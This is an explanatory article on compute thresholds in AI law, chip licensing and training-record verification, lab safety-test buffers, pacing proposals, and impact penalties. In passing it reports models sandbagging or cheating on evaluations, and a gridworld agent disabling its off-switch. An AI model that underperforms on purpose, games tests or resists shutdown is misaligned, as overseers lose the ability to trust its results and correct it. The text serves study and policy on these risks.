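In practice, a developer that rents or builds 100,000 chips for one model almost certainly knows that it will cross the threshold. If it knows *s* days before the crossing, it must notify the Commission no more than 14 − *s* days after the crossing, or by the crossing itself if *s* is 14 or more. A developer that realises on the first day of training still has until day 14, when the total compute is 4.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A developer that settles its plans two weeks before training must give notice before training starts.

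The word "known" therefore matters more than the two-week period. A regulator can use training records to determine when a company crossed the threshold, but it's harder to prove when the company knew it would. Written plans and chip contracts would be the obvious evidence.

Early notice gives the Commission time to ask questions, but the developer can continue training while answering them.

### State laws in the US

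California's main law on advanced AI, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and sets a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU figure. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), it covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model above the threshold. The law also counts compute that the developer intends to use (California Legislature, *SB 53*), so a developer can fall under it on the first day of a large training run.

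However, few of the duties apply that early. A developer must publish a transparency report about a model by the time of the model's release. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework covers their work in general and isn't tied to a particular crossing of the threshold.

The example cluster would pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations after 29 days. If the developer trained for 180 days and then released the model, it could publish the transparency report when the total was 6.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, more than six times the threshold. This is legal because the report is only due by the time the public can use the model.

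Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to match California's law more closely, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Like California's law, the amended act has a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> and requires transparency reports by release. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

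The two states differ more in how soon developers must report an incident. New York allows 72 hours and California 15 days, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both deadlines run from the incident, so they don't limit how much compute a developer has used by then. Illinois has also enacted a law on advanced AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which describes all three state laws as focusing on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

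### The federal bills

Several proposals are before Congress, but none is law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows how hard it can be to tell when a model crosses a threshold. Like California's law, it covers a developer that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model. But it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained using" more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which isn't yet true of a model on its first day of training. It also lacks California's wording about compute the developer intends to use.

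This matters because, after the bill's first year, a large developer would have 90 days from first qualifying to publish a safety framework. A large developer is one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. Suppose a company already meets both conditions and starts its first run above the threshold on the example cluster. If the 90 days start with the run, the framework is due on day 90, when the total is 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>. If they start when the total crosses 10<sup>26</sup>, it's due on day 119, when the total is 4.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

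Other duties in the July bill would apply at release. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) lists a transparency report that every frontier developer must publish before or when it deploys a model, and a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that these basic duties have no minimum revenue, so they would also apply to a small company that passed the compute threshold.

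Two newer proposals would let officials stop a release. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe it as a licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 would have made developers above a compute threshold submit their models for government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

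The SAFE AI Act is still a draft. Its sponsors published an outline in November, and Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists planned safety requirements, civil penalties and emergency powers but gives no compute threshold. According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators would test models both before the developer used them internally and before release. This would cover a period that release rules miss, because a company can use a new model for its own research long before any customer sees it.

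Approval rules like these require a check before a model is released but don't restrict training. That may be early enough for harms that come from customers using the model, but it's too late for harms that can occur during training or internal testing, such as someone stealing the model.

The SAFE AI draft would also let a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. Compute is an input, so the agency could presumably turn a threshold into a cap. Most of the measures would start only after 18 months, long enough for the example cluster to complete almost 19 runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The power to issue emergency halting orders would apply almost immediately.

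Any of these federal bills that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will need to be introduced again.

| Law or proposal | When its main duty applies | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Before training starts | Vetoed in 2024 |
| EU AI Act | At the crossing; notice up to two weeks after it, or earlier if foreseeable | In force |
| SB 53 (California) | By release; within 15 days of an incident | In force |
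| RAISE Act (New York) | By release; within 72 hours of an incident | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Within 90 days of qualifying; by release | Bill, since revised |
| MONITOR Act | Before release | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Before internal use and before release | Draft |

### Rules that come before training

SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill, is the clearest example of a rule that applies at the planning stage. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it would have required developers to have safety and security protocols and a way to shut the model down before they began training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

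The bill also dealt with the lack of final figures, which is a problem for any early rule. It covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have calculated the cost from market prices at the start of training, so a later price change couldn't have moved a model in or out of the law halfway through.

A newer Californian bill, State Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would go further and cap the compute that large developers use to build more capable systems. It belongs to a package that lawmakers put forward on 7 December 2026. The package also includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Under Becker's bill, large developers would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute between research,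 safety and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Independent reviewers would check the reports.

Overshoot means the same thing for this kind of cap as for a spending limit. If the only check is a monthly report, the state can't see an excess until the month ends. The example cluster does about 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 30 days, so a company could exceed its cap by that much, plus whatever it used while preparing the report and waiting for the review. Counting any excess against the next month's limit would at least stop it from building up.

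A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules are in place, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). This approach would not require measuring an allowance.

### When a modified model counts

Many developers build on an existing model, so lawmakers have to decide whether to count only the new compute or the old compute as well. The July version of the FRONTIER Act counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial changes the developer makes. SB 53 uses nearly the same definition.

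Operations from earlier training count toward the threshold. A developer that trains a model with 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and then adds three rounds of 10<sup>25</sup> each exceeds the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> during the third round, even though each added round uses only a tenth of that amount.

The EU treats companies that modify someone else's model more leniently. Such a company becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original model's training. Even then, the Commission limits the company's duties to documenting the changes and the new training data. A company could modify a model trained with 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP using almost 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, nearly twice the EU threshold for a new model, without becoming a provider.

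The Commission's summary of the rule compares the compute used for one modification with the compute used for the original model. If regulators apply the rule separately to each company, three companies could modify the same model in turn, each using slightly less than a third of the original compute. The final model would have taken almost twice as much compute as the original, and none of the three would have become its provider. A running total for the model would prevent this, but each company would need to know how much compute the others had used.

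SB 1047 would have used a fixed amount instead. According to another California State Assembly analysis of the bill, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would have created a new covered model. This is close to the EU's one third for an original model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but for one trained with 10<sup>27</sup>, the EU rule would allow about 3.3 × 10<sup>26</sup>, more than ten times as much.

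One argument for using a fraction is that larger models may need more compute before a change matters. But a company can sometimes change a model's behaviour considerably with very little training, so the July FRONTIER bill has a second test that doesn't depend on compute. A developer would have to publish a new transparency report if it made a significant change to how it deploys a model, such as releasing its parameters, and that change called for a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

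### Stopping a run at the limit

A government that wanted a worst-case guarantee on compute would need something like the way software reserves money before spending it. In the simplest version, the developer declares before training the most compute the run will use, and the regulator approves the run if that amount fits within the limit. The run will then not surprise the regulator, provided the developer keeps to the declared amount.

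However, a declaration does not stop the training run when it reaches the approved amount of compute. If the developer extends the run because the model is still improving, the total can exceed that amount, just as a call can exceed its reservation. The regulator would learn of the excess from later records.

Chips could enforce the limit if each one ran only under a licence for a set amount of compute. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design for Offline Licensing*, proposes a version that manufacturers could add by updating a chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it. The chip would stop working unless it held an unused licence from a regulator. Petrie estimates that existing chips could support this within a year if they had certain common security features, which Nvidia's H100 appears to have. An attacker with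 physical access could still tamper with a chip, although tampering reliably with thousands might be difficult and expensive.

For the example cluster, a total of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP comes to 10<sup>20</sup> per chip, which a chip would use up in just under three days. If the regulator issued no other licences, the cluster could not exceed the limit, even if all the chips ran at once and no one reported anything. The proof is the same as for reservations of money.

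The guarantee depends on how the chip measures its work. A chip that counts only running time needs a licence based on its top speed, because the regulator can't assume the developer will run it more slowly. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, an allowance of 10<sup>20</sup> operations lasts about 28 hours. If the chip averages 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>, it does only 40 percent of the permitted work before it stops. The developer would have to ask for more time, and the regulator would have to verify that the chip had run slowly. An accurate counter of operations would avoid this problem but would be another component to secure.

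Licences also limit the total computation that chips perform, whereas the laws count the compute that goes into one model. A company might obtain licences to serve customers but use them for training, which a regulator could address only if it knew what the chips were doing. The company might also save unused licences over several months and use them all on a single run, a problem the regulator could reduce by making licences expire.

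### Checking training records afterwards

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early and influential plan for detecting violations of rules on large training runs. The title refers to Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022. Because the plan relies on records, inspectors would usually detect a violation after it had begun.

While a chip is working, its firmware occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's parameters in a form that inspectors can check later. The developer keeps a record of the training run that is detailed enough to show how the run produced those parameters. Inspectors then take a sample of chips, ask the developer to account for the snapshots, and rerun parts of the recorded training to see whether the results match. Governments also track chip sales so that nobody can assemble a large secret cluster.

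Inspectors don't have to examine every chip, because a large run leaves traces on many of them. Suppose 5 percent of a company's chips took part in a forbidden run, and each of those chips holds a snapshot that would reveal it. If inspectors choose 100 chips at random, the chance of missing the run is about 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or 0.6 percent. If they choose 20, it is about 36 percent.

Sampling is likely to detect a run that exceeds the threshold, but not necessarily quickly. If inspectors visit every 30 days, a 100,000-chip run that starts just after one visit can use about 10<sup>26</sup> operations before the next. The risk of detection may deter a company that expects a serious penalty, but it wouldn't stop one that needs the model only once or expects to gain more than it would lose.

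Later work has tried to make the records harder to fake. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes ways for a developer to prove which data produced a model. In one, the developer commits in advance to the random numbers used in training, so it can't choose them later to fit a false story. Another relies on the fact that a model temporarily memorizes data it has just seen, so an inspector can test whether a given text was part of the run at that point. These methods caught a wide range of attempted deceptions in experiments.

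Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend combining several kinds of evidence, so that verification doesn't fail if one kind does. They consider security features inside chips, separate devices that monitor chips from outside, and methods that rely on people, such as protecting whistleblowers. They caution that many of these technologies had yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

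Licences and training records would work better together. A licence stops a chip after a known amount of compute but reveals little about what the chip was used for. Training records can show which model used the compute, but they can't prevent an excess. The current laws use neither and rely mainly on developers' reports, backed by penalties such as the fines under the AI Act.

### Is compute the right thing to measure?

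A common objection to all these rules is that compute is a poor measure of risk. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the relationship between the two is uncertain and changes quickly. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If the amount needed halved every year and a model took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train in 2026, an equally capable model would take 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2028, well below the American thresholds. A model can also become more capable by using more compute on each answer, which a limit on training compute doesn't count.

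The main defense of compute thresholds is that regulators can apply them before a model exists. Nobody can test a model's abilities before it is trained, but its developer can estimate the training compute from its plans. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that compute is fairly easy to measure and fairly easy for outsiders to verify. They recommend using it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and basing later decisions on other evidence.

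The EU rules partly follow this approach. A provider can argue that a model above the threshold isn't especially capable, and the Commission can designate an especially capable model below it. The Commission must also adjust the threshold when technology changes. The July version of the FRONTIER Act was less flexible because officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If training became more efficient, they could have used this power to exempt large models that had become ordinary, but not to cover smaller models that had become dangerous.

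How much the objection matters depends on what happens when a developer crosses the threshold. If the developer only has to send a notice, including a harmless model by mistake is a minor problem. A fixed cap would be harder to justify based on compute alone, since it would stop large but harmless training runs and let smaller, dangerous ones continue.

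## How much can a model change between safety tests?

Since compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, AI companies also test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The limit is the level of ability that would require stronger safeguards, and the tally is the latest test result. A model can improve after a test, through more training or better tools, so it may pass the limit before anyone tests it again.

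### A buffer larger than the gap

One remedy is a safety buffer. The company sets an alarm far enough below the limit that a model can't pass one test and then reach the limit before the next. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) quantified this idea. It sorted models into safety levels and placed Claude 2, the company's model at the time, at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or succeed at half of a set of tasks that test whether it could copy itself and survive without human help.

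Anthropic committed to testing for the next level after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run. It also aimed for a sixfold buffer, so the tests would trigger a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute a model would need to reach that level.

*Effective compute* is roughly the amount of computation a model would have taken to train without any improvements in training methods. If a new method halves the computation needed for the same result, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP using that method counts as 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Anthropic planned to estimate effective compute from the model's performance, such as how well it predicts text outside its training data.

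Let *L* be the effective compute at which a model reaches the next level. A model that passes a test without setting off the alarm is below *L*/6. The next test starts once effective compute has grown fourfold, when it is still below two thirds of *L*. Training can even continue during that test, as long as effective compute grows by no more than a factor of 1.5 before the result arrives:

$$\frac{L}{6} \times 4 \times 1.5 = L$$

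This is the charge-after rule with a lowered limit, except that the gains multiply instead of adding up.

The factor of 1.5 may not allow much time. Suppose the limit is 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and the alarm is at 10<sup>25</sup>. On the 100,000-chip cluster from the previous section, a model that was just under the alarm at one test would reach 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, when the next test is due, about nine days later. It would reach the limit less than six days after that. Anthropic expected serious tests to be very time-consuming, so a developer with a cluster this large might have to pause training while waiting for the results.

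Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. With a sixfold buffer, that interval would leave no room for training to continue while the tests ran. DeepMind didn't give the size of its buffer, so outsiders couldn't check whether it was larger than the interval.

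If Anthropic's alarm went off before the next level's safeguards were ready, the company would pause training. If the model had already passed the limit, Anthropic would lock down access to its parameters and consider deleting them. But if Anthropic decided the alarm had gone off too early, it could write new tests, update the policy and carry on.

The argument is weakest at *L*, because nobody knows in advance how much effective compute makes a model dangerous. If the true buffer were threefold instead of sixfold, a model could pass one test and be a third above the limit by the next.

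### What the policies require now

Later policies rely less on fixed multiples. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the fourfold trigger but let improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques build up for six months, instead of three, before a new assessment. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, centres on Risk Reports, which have rules for outside review, and on a roadmap for future safety work. When Anthropic introduced these reports in early 2026, it planned to publish one every three to six months.

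DeepMind dropped its sixfold figure in 2025. It now sets an alert threshold, meant to show when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. The threshold works like a buffer, but DeepMind has not published its size.

Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code also lets developers set the numbers themselves. Companies that sign the part on advanced models agree to run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, which can depend on time, compute or the stage of development. They also agree to include a safety margin when they define unacceptable risk, and to update their report on their most capable models at least every six months.

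Flexible intervals let a company test more often when progress speeds up. But outsiders can't use them to calculate a worst case, just as they can't with OpenAI's spending limits.

### How fast models improve

To choose a buffer, a company has to know how much a model can improve between tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes one widely used measure of progress. It gives models a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long human experts would take to do each one. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts would take, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The model usually works much faster than a person would.

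The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it had reached 27 hours for public models and was doubling about every 3.6 months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had put the doubling time at about seven months since 2019.

Suppose a company decides that a model with a 100-hour time horizon would be dangerous. The highest safe alarm is 100 hours divided by the growth between tests. If a test can also show half of the true horizon, the alarm has to be half as high again:

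| Time between tests | Growth, doubling every 7 months | Growth, doubling every 3.6 months | Highest safe alarm at the faster rate | Alarm if a test can show half the true horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold | 82 hours | 41 hours |
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 56 hours | 28 hours |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 31 hours | 15 hours |
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 10-fold | 9 hours | 4 hours |

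Models now gain about as much in three months as they used to gain in six. The last column is realistic, since METR (2026) puts the usual error in its estimates at a factor of about two in each direction, and more for recent models. The table doesn't show whether Anthropic's original buffer was large enough, because a sixfold rise in effective compute is not the same as a sixfold rise in time horizon.

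The table also assumes steady growth, but individual models can jump ahead of the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes two Claude models released two and a half months apart, with estimated horizons of about 5 and 12 hours. That is a 2.4-fold increase, while doubling every 3.6 months would give a 1.6-fold increase over the same period. A 2.4-fold jump would take a model from 55 hours, just under the table's three-month alarm, to 132 hours.

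Part of that jump may have been measurement error. The 95 percent confidence interval for the later model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the low end would mean almost no progress. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, then decided in March that this was much too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original prediction, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

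The growth rate of AI time horizons is easier to measure than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A safety alarm depends on the level, so it can be unreliable even when the trend is reliable.

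Equal multiples of task length aren't always equally difficult, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Difficulty rose more steadily for tasks longer than half an hour, so a fixed multiple makes more sense for today's models than for earlier ones.

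### What time horizons leave out

A model's time horizon on software tasks doesn't measure whether it could help make a biological weapon. Even among computer tasks, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for those that require looking at a screen than for software tasks. A company therefore needs a separate test and a separate buffer for each dangerous ability.

Models also do worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the usual charts greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. Naam calculates that, at an 80 percent success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those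 OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

If Naam is right, an alarm based on such a benchmark would often go off earlier than necessary, which wastes time but is safe. The exception is a dangerous task that resembles the benchmark, such as breaking into a computer system. Hacking has a clear test of success and requires skills similar to programming, so a model's benchmark score could be a fair guide to its hacking ability.

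### When progress speeds up

Testing at fixed intervals becomes riskier as progress accelerates. If the rate of growth doubles, the gain over a given period is squared. A company that used to see a fourfold gain between scheduled tests would then see a sixteenfold gain, far beyond a sixfold buffer.

This may already be happening at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its main finding is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

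Anthropic's original trigger for testing, a fourfold increase in effective compute, works better than a fixed schedule when progress speeds up, because the next test comes sooner. But the tests still take just as long. If effective compute grew 1.4-fold during a round of tests, the total gain would be 5.6-fold, just within the buffer. At double that rate of progress, it would grow almost twofold during the tests, for a total of 7.8-fold, and the model could pass the limit before the results arrived.

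### Abilities that a test misses

A model can gain abilities after training, without any change to its parameters, when developers find better prompts or give it better tools. Fine-tuning, a short period of further training, can add more. Anthropic allowed for some of this in 2023 by counting a model as level 3 if it could reach that level through extra techniques that cost less than 1 percent as much as its training. This reserved room for future gains, but only from techniques Anthropic knew about at the time. The three-monthly tests were meant to catch gains from later techniques.

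Anthropic planned to stop offering a model to new customers if a later test found an ability that earlier tests had missed. This would not affect any copies already stolen.

Tests can also underestimate the abilities a model already has. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that nobody could establish a true upper bound on a model's abilities. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may fail a test by refusing, even though someone could easily remove that training. A half-trained model may do badly only because it hasn't been fine-tuned yet. The original policy leaves little margin for such errors. With a sixfold buffer and a fourfold interval between tests, the buffer can run out before the next test if the last one made the model look as if it had less than two thirds of its true effective compute.

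A model might even do badly on purpose, if it could tell that a good result would lead to restrictions. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a check for this in OpenAI's GPT-5. METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning and concluded that the model probably wasn't holding back. The review also found many cases of cheating on the tests. OpenAI's answers to a checklist about the model gave METR more confidence in the results. This check depends on the written reasoning, so it would miss a plan that the model didn't write down.

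### Waiting before using a new model

Another way to deal with slow tests is to slow the development that follows them. Anthropic's chief executive called for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that safety work needs time to catch up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could extend the wait.

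Amodei wants to prevent a cycle in which each model builds its successor without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) reports that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, and that this wait could get longer over time.

A waiting period gives evaluators time to finish their tests, but it ends on schedule regardless of what they find. It becomes a check-before rule only if someone can extend it or block the model based on the results. Amodei also proposes giving the government the power to block training or use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.

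Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, object that the wait would gain too little time. Using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, they estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. At METR's growth rate, a model 14 days behind the newest has a time horizon about 8 percent shorter, and one 60 days behind has a time horizon about 32 percent shorter.

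*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives similar figures from the AI Futures Project. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait. These estimates are highly uncertain and assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only significantly more capable models, so a company might avoid the wait by making many upgrades that are each too small to count.

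In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers both periods far too short. Even if all progress stopped during each 14-day wait, six generations of models would add only 84 days. Häggström argues that a company on course for catastrophe should stop whatever its competitors do. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

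OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed an alternative on the same day as Amodei's second essay. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *AI巨头同日表态* (2026), describes it as a moving cap on capabilities relative to humans. Developers whose models crossed certain thresholds would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before going further. Progress would pause during the check, but someone would have to decide what counts as adequate. Lifland expects such decisions to be contested because little is settled about how to measure these risks, and would prefer to cap the compute that companies use for AI research.

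## Do impact penalties limit an agent's side effects?

Researchers in reinforcement learning have tried to limit what an agent changes in the world while it works. They usually use an impact penalty, which reduces the agent's reward for causing side effects but doesn't forbid them. The designer doesn't have to list every possible side effect, and the agent can still cause some when the task requires it.

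### Charging for side effects

If a designer rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room and doesn't mention the vase in its path, the robot loses no reward by breaking the vase. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but would then need more penalties for the lamp, the carpet and everything else in the room.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use one general penalty instead. At each step the agent receives

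$$r(s_t, a_t) - \lambda\, d(s_{t+1}, s'_{t+1}) .$$

Here *r* is the reward for the task, which depends on the current state of the world *s*<sub>t</sub> and the agent's action *a*<sub>t</sub>. The next state is *s*<sub>t+1</sub>, and *s*′<sub>t+1</sub> is a *baseline*, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. *d* measures how much these two states differ, and the weight λ sets the penalty for each unit of difference.

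They considered a strict constraint, such as a ban on irreversible changes, but found it too inflexible. An agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, so the ban would forbid omelettes no matter how large the reward. A penalty can allow the broken eggs and still protect a vase. Suppose the penalty is 3 points for breaking either the eggs or the vase. An agent that earns 10 points for an omelette will break the eggs, but an agent that would gain only half a point by taking a shorter path through the vase will go around it.

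### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues measure a side effect by how much harder it makes it to reach other states of the world. Let ρ(*x*, *y*) be the reachability of state *y* from state *x*. It equals 1 if the agent is already there, falls as the journey gets longer, and equals 0 if the agent can never get there. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. *Relative reachability* is the average loss over all states in the set *S*:

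$$d(s_t, s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\bigl(\rho(s'_t, s) - \rho(s_t, s),\, 0\bigr)$$

For example, suppose a gridworld, a simulated world made of squares, has four squares and one vase. The agent can be in any square and the vase can be whole or broken, so there are eight states. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example ignores distance and counts only whether the agent can reach a state. If the agent does nothing, it can still reach all eight. If it breaks the vase, it loses access to the four states with a whole vase, so the deviation is 4/8, or 0.5.

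A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline. It gives the maximum deviation of 1 for any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking 99 more. The relative reachability penalty increases with the damage, but slowly. With two vases there are 16 states. Breaking one vase makes half of them unreachable, and breaking both makes three quarters unreachable. Each further vase adds half as much to the penalty as the one before, so the penalty for breaking a hundred is less than twice the penalty for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value them, which might correct this.

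### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, look at goals instead of states. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. It then penalises any action that changes how well the agent could pursue them:

$$r_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \bigl|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

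*Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the most reward of type *i* that the agent could expect to collect if it took action *a* now, and ∅ means doing nothing. The denominator expresses the change as a share of the agent's current ability.

Suppose an agent has two auxiliary goals and could collect 10 points on each if it did nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner would reduce the points it could collect on one goal to 4 and leave the other unchanged. That is a change of 6 points out of 20, or 0.3. With a weight of 0.67, the penalty for the push is about 0.2 points.

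Random goals can help because many goals depend on the same things. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, including goals the designer forgot to specify. An agent that stays able to pursue random goals will therefore often stay able to do what the designer wanted.

AUP penalizes gains in an agent's ability to pursue goals as well as losses. Suppose an agent will be shut down if it does nothing, leaving it unable to pursue any goal. Disabling the off-switch would make it much more able to pursue goals than doing nothing would, so AUP discourages this, while a penalty on losses alone would not.

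### Gridworld results

The choice of baseline strongly affects what an agent does. Krakovna and colleagues tested three:

- The *starting state* is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted.
- The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a person who eats it. With the starting state as the baseline, the eaten sushi counts as a deviation, so the agent takes the sushi off the belt. In another, a vase will fall off the end of the belt and break unless the agent removes it, which earns 50 points. Under the inaction baseline the vase breaks, so a saved vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent therefore collects the 50 points and then puts the vase back on the belt. Stepwise inaction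 avoids both problems because it penalizes each change only once, when the agent makes it.

In a third gridworld, the shortest route to a goal pushes a box into a corner, where the agent can't get it out. Relative reachability and attainable utility both led the agent to take a longer, safer route with all three baselines. On a scale where 0 is the unsafe behaviour and 1 is the best possible, an agent without any penalty scored 0 in this test, 0.8 in the sushi test and 0.98 in the vase test. Only the box test therefore shows a penalty preventing much damage. The other two mainly check that the penalty doesn't cause new problems.

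Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty and kept the one with the best score. The score included safety, which the agent couldn't observe. The designer of a real agent would rarely have a score like this for choosing the weight.

Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds, each with one mistake for the agent to avoid: trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

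| Version | Tests passed | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| AUP with planning and stepwise inaction | 5 | None |
| AUP learned without a model of the world | 4 | Off-switch |
| AUP with the inaction baseline | 4 | Vase |
| AUP that charges only for losses | 4 | Off-switch |
| AUP with the starting-state baseline | 3 | Off-switch, pallet |
| Relative reachability with the inaction baseline | 3 | Off-switch, vase |
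| No penalty | 2 | Crate, person, off-switch |

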